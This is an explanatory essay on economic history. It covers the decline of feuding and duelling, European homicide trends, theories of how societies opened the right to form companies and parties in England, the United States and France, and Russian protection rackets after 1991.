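The princes wanted to enforce the ban on feuding because robbers reduced their tax revenue, as they did for Olson's stationary bandit. The princes also lost less from the ban than the knights did. It applied to them too, but they kept their armies and went on fighting each other and the emperor, as in the Schmalkaldic War of 1546–47. This explanation fits the events best, because the law and the court had existed for 28 years before the campaigns of 1523, and feuding became really dangerous only when alliances of princes and cities marched. The court probably mattered more afterwards, since it let the defeated knights pursue their claims against each other and sometimes against the princes. Nobles could use the law to settle disputes with each other long before their peasants could rely on it.

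### The duel as a test of character

As feuds declined, European gentlemen took up the duel of honour, which lasted from about 1500 to 1900. A duel endangered only two people, so it did far less damage than a feud, in which villages could be burned. Duels are also harder to explain than feuds, because the winner took nothing from the loser.

*The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed, 2006) explains several odd features of dueling. Duels were illegal and private, yet other members of society attended them. They followed strict codes, often arose from trivial incidents, and became less deadly over time. Some people were not allowed to fight. Allen and Reed trace these features to patronage, which determined who got high office. A patron could not sue an appointee who betrayed him, so he wanted someone with a lot to lose from disgrace. Allen and Reed call what the appointee could lose his social capital,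 meaning his investment in connections and standing. In their account, duels helped show who had social capital, which outsiders could not measure.

Suppose that a place in good society is worth 100 to a man who has spent years on his connections and 20 to one who has not, and that society expels anyone who refuses a challenge. Both men value their lives at 700, and each participant in a duel has a one in fourteen chance of dying, which is one contemporary estimate of the risk. The expected loss from fighting is therefore 50, so the well-connected man fights and the other refuses. Everyone can then tell which man has spent years on his connections.

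The test works only within a certain range of danger. With these numbers, both men would fight if the risk of death were below about 3%, and neither would if it were above 14%. The quarrel can be trivial, since its only purpose is to start the test. Skill has to matter little, because otherwise a crack shot could pass the test without having invested in anything. English practice fits this requirement. In 1827 *The Times* reported that persons of distinction were attending a pistol gallery in the Haymarket, and warned that this would count against them in court if they killed someone in a duel.

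Kingston and Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, connect the duel with borrowing instead. In their model, people meet repeatedly at random, and under some conditions they must fight to keep their credit and standing. Much of the evidence comes from the American South. Planters there owned land and slaves, which they could not sell quickly, and owed debts that their creditors could call in at almost any time. If people came to doubt a planter's word, his creditors could all demand payment at once, as in a run on a bank, and ruin him even if his estate was worth more than his debts.

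Honour, in this account, largely meant a reputation for telling the truth and paying what one owed. Pulling a man's nose was a grave insult because it symbolised exposing him as a liar. The insulted man sent a friend, called his second, to ask for a retraction. If none came, he could issue a challenge, which forced the accuser to risk his life or admit to lying. Kingston and Wright add that lenders had little reason to discourage duels. A borrower who survived kept his credit, and if he died, an executor wound up his estate slowly, which avoided the forced sales that hurt creditors in a financial panic.

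They point out that duelling flourished where lending was personal, as in the South, and faded where banks examined accounts, as in the North. But North and South also differed in many other ways, above all in slavery. English evidence also fits their theory poorly, because merchants lived on credit and hardly ever duelled. Banks's *Killing with Courtesy* (2008) samples Manchester newspapers from the early nineteenth century and finds no duel nearer than Liverpool, where two militia officers fought. In a similar sample from Hampshire, which had a naval port and garrisons, at least 17 duellists were military men. Duelling therefore looks more like a test for membership of a closed profession than a test of creditworthiness.

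The risk of death is also uncertain, because duels were secret and newspapers were more likely to report the fatal ones. Kingston and Wright guess that a duellist had about a 50% chance of dying, far higher than one in fourteen. An Italian tally of 3,918 duels between 1879 and 1899 includes only 20 deaths, or about one per 200 duels. Duels this safe cannot have separated people by their willingness to risk death. They may have survived as a custom or a form of publicity after they stopped working as a test.

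### Why harsh laws failed

In 1602 Henry IV of France made duelling a crime against the crown, punishable by death, but he then pardoned thousands of duellists. In 1626 Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister, reduced the penalties for lesser offences so that judges might impose them. The next year the crown beheaded the Count of Bouteville, a veteran of more than twenty duels, who had fought in broad daylight on a Paris square. Louis XIV issued further edicts and had the marshals of France settle quarrels over honour, but Frenchmen continued to duel until the First World War.

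The example above helps explain why. The well-connected man loses 100 if he refuses a challenge and only 50, on average, if he fights. To deter him, the state must add an expected penalty of more than 50. If the penalty is death, it must execute more than one duellist in fourteen, which makes execution as great a danger as the opponent. Kings did not want to kill their own officers at that rate. The state could also discourage duels by reducing what a man lost by refusing.

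English law treated killing in a duel as murder, but juries seldom convicted. When Lord Cardigan wounded a former officer of his regiment in a duel in 1840, the House of Lords acquitted him because the prosecution had not properly proved the victim's full name. The army also punished men who obeyed the law. Banks recounts that when a Captain Bulkley asked for an official inquiry into another captain's offensive behaviour in 1785, his fellow officers refused to speak to him until he had fought the man.

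In 1843 a lieutenant killed his brother-in-law, Colonel Fawcett, in a duel in London, and the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension. The army changed its rules the following year. An officer who duelled could now lose his commission, and the army declared that honourable men could properly offer and accept apologies. This gave officers official assurance that they could refuse a challenge without disgrace. The last fatal duel in England took place in 1852, between two Frenchmen.

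The army's rules cannot be the whole reason, because other professions had already given up duelling. Banks counted five encounters involving lawyers between 1790 and 1794, but found firm evidence of only seven between 1800 and 1840. The historians Donna Andrew and James Kelly mainly credit a growing middle class that rejected aristocratic ideas of honour. This fits the early withdrawal of lawyers and the ridicule in the press, where the stock comic duellist was a tailor. It is less clear why middle-class opinion would have mattered to officers, who did not seek merchants' approval.

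Dueling ended in Britain before patronage did, which is hard to reconcile with Allen and Reed's theory that the duel existed to make patronage safe. Britain filled most of its civil service by patronage until after the middle of the nineteenth century, and officers could buy their commissions until 1871.

Duelling ended fairly abruptly. Shootings fell from 17% of homicides in Kent in the 1830s to 2% in the 1840s. Not all of these shootings were duels, and there were few cases, but the fall was much too fast to reflect a change in the kind of people living there.

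### Homicide over seven centuries

Feuds and duels were a small part of all violence. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 local estimates of homicide rates, collected from more than ninety publications, with modern national statistics. The table gives the average number of killings per 100,000 people a year for some of the paper's periods. An asterisk marks a figure based on fewer than five estimates.

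| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

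Medieval homicide rates are rough estimates. In 1278, London's judges recorded 145 killings over a 25-year period, or about six a year. If the city had 40,000 people, the rate was about 15 per 100,000 people a year. If it had 80,000, as some historians think, the rate was half that. The English records also have a gap of about two centuries before 1560, so nobody knows when the decline there began.

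The apparent fall in killings in Germany around 1400 probably reflects a change in sources. For the fourteenth century, historians rely on lists of people whom cities banished, including many suspects who had fled. For the fifteenth, they rely on trial records, which include fewer of the killers. The German series therefore cannot show whether the peace of 1495 reduced killing.

Other errors would make the true decline larger than the recorded one. In early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only a tenth of homicides led to a suspect in court, and courts later became more efficient. Better medicine cannot explain much of the fall before the late nineteenth century, because doctors could do little for the wounded until then. An error of 50% or even 100% in a population estimate matters less when the rate falls by a factor of ten or more. The broad decline in northern Europe is therefore fairly secure,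 though the rate for any one medieval town is uncertain.

Eisner found signs that the upper classes withdrew from violence more than others did. Nobles made up about 4% of the population of fourteenth-century Venice, but 22% of the people in its assault records and 20% of those in its rape records. Their share of murders was no higher than their share of the population. In Sardinia, where banditry and vendettas continued, nobles committed 51 recorded homicides between 1767 and 1789, or 37 per 100,000 a year, about the same rate as everyone else on the island. In Amsterdam, by contrast, wealthy churchgoers seem to have given up violence after 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. Eisner presents the withdrawal of elites as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from scattered studies.

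Most of the decline in killings was in public fights between men. Women were about 7% of victims up to the sixteenth century and 27% in the eighteenth, when far fewer men were killing each other. This fits the theory of the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued in the 1930s that people learned self-control as states monopolised force and as trade made them depend on more strangers. It counts in his favour that he wrote before historians had these figures, whereas Eisner notes that scholars devised most other explanations after they had seen the trend. But Elias's theory does not easily explain why different countries changed at such different times.

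### Did violent men lose out?

If violence stopped bringing rewards, violent families may have died out, or they may have survived and behaved differently. *Lifespans of the European Elite, 800–1800* (Cummins 2017) provides relevant evidence from digitised family trees of 115,650 European nobles who lived past the age of 20. Cummins estimates that about 30% of noblemen died in battle before 1550, and less than 5% afterwards.

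Family trees rarely give a cause of death, so Cummins looked for dates on which suspiciously many nobles died. If the trees record 50 deaths in a year, two will almost certainly fall on the same day by chance. Three deaths on one day would happen by chance in only about one year in eight, so he counts them as likely battle deaths. The ten most common dates of death in his data all match major battles. The method wrongly flags a few women and could also count plague deaths as battle deaths, but plague should have inflated the later figures and so hidden some of the decline.

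The series also misses people killed singly, such as a knight ambushed in a feud or a gentleman shot in a duel, because each leaves only one death on an ordinary date. It therefore measures warfare rather than private violence. The sample leans heavily towards England and later centuries, and it omits many families that died out before anyone compiled their family tree. Cummins could not tell whether the most violent families were among them.

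Even so, the timing makes it unlikely that selection between families caused most of the decline. If the 30% came from fighting families and sons always behaved like their fathers, a fall to 5% in a century, or about four generations, would have required the other families to have 1.7 times as many surviving sons in every generation. Real sons are less like their fathers than this, so the true gap would have to be even wider. The share had also stayed near 30% for more than 600 years, when it should have been falling all along if death in battle had been eliminating warlike families.

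Cummins points to changes in warfare to explain the decline in violent deaths among nobles. Artillery, infantry and standing armies replaced the mounted noble, who became an officer and increasingly led from the rear. Nobles kept their taste for military life, and the religious wars of the sixteenth century were aristocratic feuds at least as much as earlier wars had been. Some of the decline therefore happened because nobles sent infantry to fight and die in their place, and they had not necessarily become more peaceful.

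Selection did act on organisations. A knight's band of horsemen could not survive against a league of princes with cannon, and the bands disappeared while many of the families remained. The knight Götz von Berlichingen was confined to his castle for several years after leading rebels in the Peasants' War of 1525. Emperor Charles V then released him, and he fought for the Empire against the Ottomans and the French. He died at home in 1562, at about 82, and his family still exists.

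## Opening the right to form organisations: England, France and the United States

The German nobles who lost the right to wage private war kept many of their other privileges. Across Europe, birth or royal favour still decided who could hold high office, trade with certain countries or start a company. North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) argued in *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders* that for most of history a fairly closed society seemed the natural way to control the people best at using force. Over the past two centuries, a few countries have kept the peace while letting almost anyone start a business or a political party. Britain, France and the United States are the main examples.

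### Privileges that keep the peace

Olson's stationary bandit is a single ruler who has already beaten his rivals. In *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) start instead from the premise that in most societies many people can raise an armed band and nobody can disarm them all. In a limited-access order, or natural state, these people form a ruling coalition. They share out land, trade, offices and the right to run organisations, and exclude everyone else. This exclusion creates rents, which the members would lose if they fought each other.

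In an invented example, two lords each hold a trading monopoly that earns 30. Either could start a war for a prize worth 60. War costs a lord 20, gives him an even chance of winning and stops all trade, so he can expect to net 10. Both lords keep the peace because their monopolies earn more than that. If the king opened their trades to everyone, competition might cut each lord's income from 30 to 5, and both would rather fight. If the monopolies stayed in place but one lord hired better soldiers and raised his chance of winning to 90%, he could expect 34 from a war, so the coalition would have to offer him a larger monopoly to keep the peace.

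Foreign advisers who press a country to open its markets may therefore dismantle the arrangement that keeps it peaceful. North and colleagues think this is why so many development programmes fail. Elites sabotage the reforms, and ordinary people may put up with a closed system to keep order. The Sun City agreement in Congo was a bargain of this type, but it also encouraged new rebellions, a drawback that receives little attention in the theory.

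North and colleagues divide limited-access orders into three rough types. In fragile ones, such as Somalia when they wrote, the state can barely survive. In basic ones, such as North Korea, every lasting organisation is tied to the state. Mature ones, such as India and most of Latin America, have many private companies and associations, but elites still control access to them. A country can move along this range in either direction.

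### What elites gain from common rules

According to North and colleagues, a society stands on the doorstep of open access when elites have the rule of law among themselves, organisations can outlive their members, and the state has consolidated control of the armed forces. Elites may bring about each of these conditions for selfish reasons.

A baron whose rights depend on the king's friendship may lose them when the king dies or changes his mind. If the law gives every baron the same rights, a baron no longer has to buy the king's favour, and the other barons have a reason to object when the king cheats him.

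Wealthy families also gain from organisations that continue after a founder's death, because such organisations can borrow for decades and sign long contracts. But they need a state that continues after its ruler's death, since a king's personal promise does not bind his heir.

Control of the army is the hardest condition to meet. Where factions have their own armed men, every rich family needs guards or an ally who has some. A single army would save this expense, but its commander could rob them all, so they have reason to accept it only if they trust the rules that bind him. North and colleagues suspect that this condition has become harder to meet since the Second World War. Foreign aid and secure borders now keep in place weak governments that a neighbour would once have conquered.

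Company shares show how a privilege can spread. If courts protected a share only while a duke owned it, he could sell it only to people of his own rank. He would get a better price if courts also protected it when a rich merchant owned it. Dukes would therefore profit from extending their rights as shareholders to merchants.

A country that meets the doorstep conditions does not have to go further. It does so when elites see more advantage in competing under common rules than in protecting one another's monopolies. They then hold their rights as citizens instead of as dukes or earls, which makes it easier to extend the same status to more people.

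### Why open entry might last

In an open-access order, any citizen can form an organisation that the law upholds on the same terms as any other. Not everyone has to be a citizen. North and colleagues suggest that a society in which 5% of people have these rights is probably still a limited-access order, while one in which a third or more have them can probably sustain open access.

Competition then erodes rents. A firm can still earn unusual profits by inventing something, but only until others catch up. Its owners would like the government to keep rivals out, and politicians would like to sell them that protection. North and colleagues argue that both find this hard, because the people who would lose from a new monopoly can organise against it. Politicians also cannot easily cut off their opponents' money when they do not control who gets rich. Open markets and competitive elections therefore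 help to sustain each other.

Elections change much less where rulers control the economy. A governing party can make a district's water and electricity depend on how the district votes, and people who prefer the opposition then vote for the government to keep their services.

Olson's work on lobbies suggests that the freedom to organise may not stop a privilege when its cost is spread over many people. Suppose a tariff brings 1,000 manufacturers $1,000 each and costs ten million customers 20 cents each. The customers lose twice as much in total, but none of them will join an association to save 20 cents. The freedom to organise does most to stop a privilege when the losers are a few rival firms with a lot at stake. North and colleagues reply that many groups seeking privileges will obstruct one another. That is plausible when they want the same privilege, but less so when each wants a different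 one and the public pays for them all.

### England in 1688: making a king's promise believable

North and Weingast had worked out part of this argument in a 1989 article on England's Glorious Revolution. A king nobody can sue has trouble borrowing, because lenders know he may not repay. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt, owed mostly to London bankers. Economists call a commitment credible when others can see that the person who made it will have reason to keep it, or no way to escape it.

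In 1688 William of Orange invaded England, and early the next year Parliament gave him and his wife Mary the throne. From then on, the crown depended on Parliament for money. Many of the government's creditors sat in Parliament or had friends there, so members had a reason to vote for the taxes that would repay the loans. An act of 1701 also barred future kings from dismissing judges at will.

North and Weingast's main evidence was public borrowing. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14% on long-term loans in 1693, 6% to 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. Greater trust could have lowered these rates. If safe loans pay 5% and a lender fears a one in twelve chance of losing everything within the year, he needs about 14.5% to earn as much on average as he would from a safe loan. If the risk falls to one in fifty, he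 needs about 7%.

But the 14% rate dates from five years after William's invasion, during a war with France. Measuring the later fall from that rate therefore does not compare England before and after the settlement, and peace alone would have brought rates down.

In 1996 Gregory Clark tested whether the 1688 settlement had made private property safer. If landowners had feared confiscation before then, buyers would have paid less for land that brought in a given rent, and their returns would have been higher. Clark's long series of returns on land and similar assets had no break around 1688, and he concluded that private property had been secure in England long before. This undermines the idea that the settlement made property safe in general, though the settlement may still have protected people who lent to the government.

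Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh examined those loans in 2006 and found that the government's interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution. The rates rose and fell with wars and with rates in Holland, where no such reform had just taken place. If lenders valued the new constitution, they took a generation or more to charge less interest. The rapid growth of the debt is stronger evidence that they valued it, because people lent Parliament's government sums that no earlier king had raised, though the government also had a much larger war to pay for.

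The settlement gave elites more protection from the king but opened few opportunities to anyone else. Parliament granted the Bank of England a charter in 1694 and later barred other large banks from competing with it. In 1720 Parliament banned people from running joint-stock companies, which had tradable shares, without official authority. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023) note in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality* that Robert Walpole, the dominant minister of the 1720s and 1730s, used economic privileges to build his majority in Parliament.

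### Company charters as political favours

The founders of the United States knew and feared Walpole's methods. They divided power between branches of government so that no faction could use it as he had. But state legislatures soon used corporations in much the same way.

A corporation can own property and make contracts in its own name, and it can outlive its owners. In the early United States, a business could usually become a corporation only if a state legislature passed a special act granting it a charter. Political factions needed money and campaign workers but had few government jobs to give in return, so they rewarded their supporters with charters and other favours. In the years before 1851 that Lamoreaux and Wallis sampled, such special acts made up between 77% and 91% of the laws Indiana's legislature passed. Each legislator wanted to grant his own favours freely and rarely objected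 to anyone else's.

Bank charters were the most valuable charters. In most years of the 1830s, New York's legislature granted fewer than a tenth of those requested. It gave them to prominent supporters of the ruling faction, and lesser supporters received shares they could resell at a quick profit. The opposition complained of corruption but did the same in office, because a faction that gave up the practice risked losing power.

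New York opened banking in the late 1830s to anyone who met its published conditions. Its bank capital rose from $16 per person in 1837 to $29 in 1860. Pennsylvania, where the legislature controlled charters until 1860, had $9 per person that year. Massachusetts, whose legislature had effectively opened banking by the 1820s, had $54. New York was also becoming the country's financial centre, which would have drawn in capital anyway.

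For manufacturing, the main reform was the general incorporation act, which let founders create a corporation by filing a certificate. In *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, Hilt (2017) searched the laws of every state and found that New York passed the first such act in 1811. It limited firms to $100,000 of capital and a life of twenty years. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois copied it but later repealed their acts. Most states passed theirs after 1845, and by 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organised territories had one.

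These acts often changed little while legislatures could still grant special charters. Pennsylvania passed one in 1849, and fewer than a dozen companies used it in the next five years. In 1855 alone, its legislature passed 196 special acts to create or amend business corporations. The Panorama's *States, Not Nation* (2021) attributes the real change to state constitutions that banned special laws, beginning with Indiana's in 1851.

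State debt defaults prepared the way for new incorporation rules in the United States. In the 1830s, political leaders in Indiana won support for a canal by adding expensive local projects to the bill, and in 1841 the state defaulted on its debts. Seven other states and the Territory of Florida defaulted in 1841 or 1842. According to *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption* (Wallis 2005), eleven states adopted constitutions between 1842 and 1852 that changed the rules for both public debt and incorporation. Most other states banned special laws over the following decades.

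Some party leaders also wanted a ban for their own purposes. In Pennsylvania, local Republican factions depended on special favours and sometimes sided with the Democrats against each other. The party's leaders pushed for a constitutional convention to abolish those favours, and the party was much more obedient afterwards. This fits the theory's claim that elites open access when it suits them.

### What the bans changed

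The bans on special acts changed how legislatures worked. In Indiana, general laws rarely made up more than a tenth of the total before the 1851 constitution and never fell below 40% afterwards. Neighbouring Illinois passed growing numbers of special acts until it adopted a similar constitution in 1870, and then its share of general laws rose too. Because the change came at different times in two similar states, a national trend is unlikely to explain it.

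The effect on the number of companies is less certain. New Jersey banned special charters in 1875. It created an average of 145 corporations a year between 1866 and 1875, 386 in the 1880s and 1,136 in the 1890s, but by then it had also loosened its law to attract companies from other states. Lamoreaux and Wallis compare New Jersey with Ohio, which had banned special charters in 1851. Ohio created 2.2 times as many corporations as New Jersey in the decade after the Civil War and 1.5 times as many in the 1880s.

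Ohio had almost three times as many people as New Jersey in 1870, so New Jersey was already creating more corporations per person while it still granted special charters. The narrowing of the gap is better evidence because it was larger than population changes in the two states can explain, though New Jersey was also industrialising beside New York City.

Small firms took part in the growth. In Ohio, companies with less than $100,000 of authorised capital rose from 40% or 50% of new corporations to over 80% during the last third of the century. The number of banks in the country grew from 12,427 in 1900 to 27,236 in 1914.

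Hilt's evidence shows that a state could give broad access without a general law. The five eastern states that had none in 1860 were Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Delaware and South Carolina. By 1840, these states had granted more than twice as many business charters per person as those that later adopted a general law. All but South Carolina were small, so founders could easily reach the state capital and could threaten to move to a neighbouring state. Connecticut never adopted a constitutional ban on special laws.

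General incorporation laws did not guarantee open access. Some treated individuals alike within broad groups but excluded other groups entirely. Georgia's applied only to "free white citizens of the State", and Maryland barred free Black people from forming corporations. In Mississippi, the governor could refuse any application. Indiana's constitution of 1851, the model for the reform, also forbade Black people to move to the state.

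Businesses also began to seek favours by giving money to candidates who would tilt the general laws towards them, instead of asking for laws that named them, as they once had. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2020), railroads and other large companies still gained considerable market power, and most states responded with regulatory commissions and antitrust laws. For decades, small bankers kept large banks from opening branches near them.

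Starting a political party became harder in some respects while starting a business became easier. A new party had once needed little more than access to a printer, because parties supplied their own ballots. Around the end of the nineteenth century, states began printing the ballots and required new parties to collect signatures or win a minimum share of the vote. Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that this helped to produce two lasting parties, each of which respected the rules because it expected to return to power. They may be right, but the stability came partly from keeping competitors out, as it does in a limited-access order.

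### Britain and France

From 1844, Britain let companies incorporate by registering, and from 1855 it let shareholders limit their losses to what they had invested. Nearly 5,000 limited companies registered between 1856 and 1865, though many failed quickly or never began business.

From 1807, a French company needed the government's permission to give all its owners limited liability. The government approved roughly 650 such companies in sixty years. Businesspeople could avoid the restriction by forming a partnership with tradable shares, but the partners who managed it remained liable for all its debts. The number of approved companies therefore understates how many people could raise money from strangers. A law of 1867 ended the need for permission.

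| Place | Incorporation by registration | Who could vote at the time | Date by which the theory places the country in open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1844 | About one man in five in England and Wales | 1850 |
| Indiana | 1852 | Adult white men | 1850 (United States) |
| France | 1867 | Adult men, under an emperor | 1880 |

In the American North, most white men could vote before they could freely form corporations, and North and colleagues describe how political opening then forced the economy to open. In France, Napoleon III's government let people form companies freely while the emperor still dominated politics, but trade unions remained illegal until 1884 and there was no general right to form associations until 1901. In Britain, about a tenth of adults could vote in 1850, well short of the suggested third, but people without a vote could found companies and societies. All three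 histories fit North and colleagues' theory because it allows either politics or the economy to open first, but for the same reason it offers little guidance on which reform a country should try first.

### What researchers have tested

North, Wallis and Weingast set out the full theory in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). They chose not to give it a formal model or testable hypotheses, as van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016) note in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*. Only a small part of its causal argument has come close to being tested. The best evidence covers the step from banning special charters to passing general laws, which states took at different times. There is weaker evidence of the same kind that more companies followed. Studies of interest rates after 1688 have tested whether limits on a ruler made his promises credible, with mixed results. The two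 largest claims, that rents prevent violence and that political and economic competition sustain each other, rest on case histories and correlations.

Lamoreaux and Wallis correlate income per person with a democracy score for countries in 2000. Without the Middle Eastern oil exporters, the correlation across all countries is 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. Among the poorest 70 countries it is close to zero. They infer that elections alone do little for an economy and that wealth goes with democracy only in a group of advanced countries, but they add that the correlations do not prove causation. Because no index records how open each economy is, they had to use income as their measure of advanced capitalism, so the figures cannot separate the effect of open access from that of wealth itself.

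The theory's categories have the same problem. North and colleagues classed every low- and middle-income country in 2007 as a limited-access order. If poverty is enough to put a country in that category, then limited-access orders are poor by definition, and their poverty is not evidence for the theory. Wallis himself warned in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* (2008) against defining institutions by their results instead of by observable structures. A fair test would first record how many officials can refuse to register a company or a party, and only then look at incomes. Hilt did something like this for the American states by reading their statutes. India would be a hard case, because it was poor in 2007 but had held competitive elections for decades.

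Van Bavel and colleagues question the account of the limited-access order. North and colleagues assume that armed men want to belong to the ruling coalition, but a warlord outside it can take more from each farmer. For example, a member who taxes land yielding 100 at 40% gets 40, while a warlord who holds half as much land and takes everything gets 50. If new methods make farmers respond more to low taxes, the coalition might cut its rate to 30% on land that now yields 150. The member then gets 45 and the warlord 75, so more men leave, until there are so many warlords that leaving no longer makes a man better off. A more productive economy can therefore weaken the coalition that keeps order, unless its members become better at fighting together.

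Their second objection is that craftsmen, merchants and peasants in western Europe founded thousands of guilds, town communities and village associations from the eleventh century. This conflicts with North and colleagues' view that in a limited-access order elites found organisations and the state supports them. Many of these medieval groups ran their own courts and bargained over taxes. In 1302, Flemish militias from guilds, towns and villages defeated an army that included 2,500 noble knights. In the model, armed elites also gain from such organisations at first, because production rises, but lose once the producers can protect most of what they make.

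Van Bavel and colleagues therefore date the relevant changes several centuries earlier than the book does. They point out that medieval growth was strongest in Italy and the Low Countries, where independent towns were also strongest. Towns may have caused the growth, but trade could also have made both regions rich and their towns powerful. Some towns and guilds were also predatory. Florence exploited its countryside, and guilds worked against producers who were not members.

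Young (2019) argues in *Carolingians at the Doorstep* that the Carolingians, who ruled much of western Europe in the eighth and ninth centuries, made significant progress towards the doorstep conditions. They made relations among elites less personal by giving conquered and confiscated land to their followers, building ties with the Church and holding regular assemblies. In *Hospitalitas* (2017), he traces the medieval balance of power between kings and armed landowners to barbarian settlements of the fifth and sixth centuries. If he is right, Europe spent about a thousand years approaching the transition. The theory allows for this because nothing in it forces a society to make the transition, but it then explains little about why the change came when it did.

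Countries that stopped at the doorstep would test the theory best. Latin American states have had constitutions modelled on the American one for two centuries, and North and colleagues still class them as limited-access orders. They place Germany on the doorstep in 1913. It had allowed free incorporation since 1870, and all adult men could vote for its parliament, but under the Nazis it went back to a system in which organisations depended on the ruling party. A defender of the theory could say that Germany never fully met the third condition, because the army answered to the emperor and not to parliament. That reading is reasonable, but it would be stronger evidence for the theory if someone had made it before 1914.

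West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea opened the right to form organisations after 1945. North and colleagues suggest that they did so because states on the front line of the Cold War needed strong economies to support their armies. However, North Korea was on the same front line and did not open this right.

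## Russia after 1991: from protection rackets to seizure through the courts

The Soviet Union let people start small private businesses in the late 1980s, but its police saw little reason to protect them. Between 1992 and 1995, the Russian government privatised more than 100,000 small enterprises and nearly 18,000 larger ones. For most of the 1990s, many of the new owners paid gangs, security firms or moonlighting policemen for protection. In the 2000s the state regained control of force and the gangs faded. Enforcement became stronger but not impartial, and raiders and officials increasingly used the police and courts to take companies.

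### Protection for sale

The sociologist Vadim Volkov described the business of Russian gangs in *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak* (1998), and interviewed gang members, policemen, heads of security firms and businesspeople for *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002). Gangs started by collecting debts and selling protection from other gangs. Later they also vouched for their clients in business deals, got them licences and tax exemptions, and sent fire or health inspectors to trouble the clients' competitors. A gang usually charged 20% to 30% of a client's profit and kept half of any debt it recovered.

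Many clients paid because the gang threatened them, but others found the gang useful. These clients had often made their first money illegally and wanted nothing to do with the police, and the courts could not enforce their own decisions. Volkov thought taxes were so heavy that paying a gang could cost less than doing business legally, though nobody had calculated this. Frye and Zhuravskaya surveyed shopkeepers in three cities for *Rackets, Regulation and the Rule of Law* and found, consistent with Volkov's view, that those who faced heavier regulation were more likely to have dealings with a racket.

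Before two companies signed a contract, each asked whom the other "worked with". Their protectors then met, checked each other's credentials and guaranteed the deal. If one side failed to pay, the protectors met again and either agreed on compensation or fought. Fighting was expensive, especially for the firms on both sides, so gangs preferred to rely on their reputations. Leaders licensed their names to smaller groups for a share of the takings. One young man killed the manager of an airport in St Petersburg for $500 and the right to say he belonged to the Murmansk gang. As in a German feud, the system could make people keep their contracts, but the result of a dispute depended on who had the stronger protector.

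Some gangs became investors in three stages, which their members called "getting", "controlling" and "holding a share". A gang first took cash from a business, then installed its own bookkeeper, and finally invested money and placed someone on the board, after which it might claim up to half of the profit. Volkov attributes the change to competition between gangs, which made a lasting relationship with a client worth more than a single large payment. A larger share also gave a gang more reason to invest, as it does for Olson's stationary bandit. St Petersburg's Tambov gang apparently came to own most of a company that dominated the city's petrol market.

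A 1992 law legalized private security firms, and by the end of 1997 there were more than 10,000, with about 140,000 employees. Former officers of the KGB, the police and military intelligence ran most of the large ones. The firms charged 15% to 40% for recovering a debt, which was less than gangs charged. But Volkov noticed that the firms had an interest in keeping some gangs in business, because clients who felt safe would not need a security firm.

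### Why firms went to court

In *Demand for Law and the Security of Property Rights* (2017), Gans-Morse investigated why firms gave up these methods. He interviewed 90 people from firms, law practices and security agencies in 2009 and surveyed 301 firms in eight cities in 2010. The table compares his results and other figures from the 2000s with earlier ones.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
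| Businesspeople murdered in a year, Moscow and surrounding regions | 213 (1997) | 33 (2005) |
| Firms that sometimes or often faced threats or violence | about 40% (1997) | under 5% (2010) |
| Small businesses with recent contact with a racket | over 40% (1996) | under 8% (2010) |
| Cases that firms brought in the commercial courts | about 200,000 (1994) | over 1 million (2010) |

The surveys covered different kinds of firms, but that difference cannot easily explain changes this large. Firms reported fewer violations of their rights in 2007 than in 2000, so the rise in lawsuits probably does not reflect more disputes. In 2010, 54% of firms said they were more willing to go to court than ten years before, and 6% said they were less willing.

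Better courts cannot explain much of this, because firms thought them only slightly more honest and impartial in 2005 than in 1999. Gans-Morse offers three other reasons, starting with taxes. A firm that hid income from the tax authorities could not sue anyone without risking exposure. After the government cut and simplified taxes, more firms declared their income. The share of respondents who said a typical firm reported at least 90% of its sales rose from 42% in 1999 to 65% in 2005.

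Ownership also became more concentrated. Privatisation had scattered shares among workers, managers and investment funds, so anyone in control of a factory did best to strip its assets before somebody else did. In 1995 fewer than 15% of industrial firms had a majority shareholder, but about three quarters did by the mid-2000s. An owner who expects to collect the profits for years has more to lose from a scandal or a prosecution. Finally, firms expected better behaviour from each other. About 66% said most of their business partners tried to obey the law, while only 31% said this had been true ten years earlier.

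A version of his model with invented numbers shows how these reasons combine. Two firms dispute an asset worth 100. If both go to court, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner keeps 80 after costs. A firm that wins by force or bribery keeps 40. A firm using these methods always beats a rival that relies on the law, unless the state catches it. The state catches one illegal attempt in ten and takes the asset away, returning it to the rival if the rival relied on the law.

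A firm can expect 40 from going to court and 36 from cheating if all other firms go to court, but 8 and 18 if they all cheat. Going to court is therefore the better choice only when more than about 71% of other firms do so. If winning in court would also expose 30 in unpaid tax, the firm can expect only 25 from going to court even when all the others do, so it always cheats. Honest accounts make it possible for firms to rely on the law, but firms also need to expect each other to use it.

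The survey supports parts of this account. Firms in trades that hid more of their sales were somewhat less inclined to go to court, and much more inclined to turn to a gang or ask an official for a favour. Privatised firms with a controlling owner were less inclined to use corrupt methods, but no less inclined to hire a gang. These comparisons are from one year, so they cannot show that reporting sales honestly made firms turn to the law. The government carried out the tax reform, so it may deserve more credit than Gans-Morse gives it.

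### Stealing a company with documents

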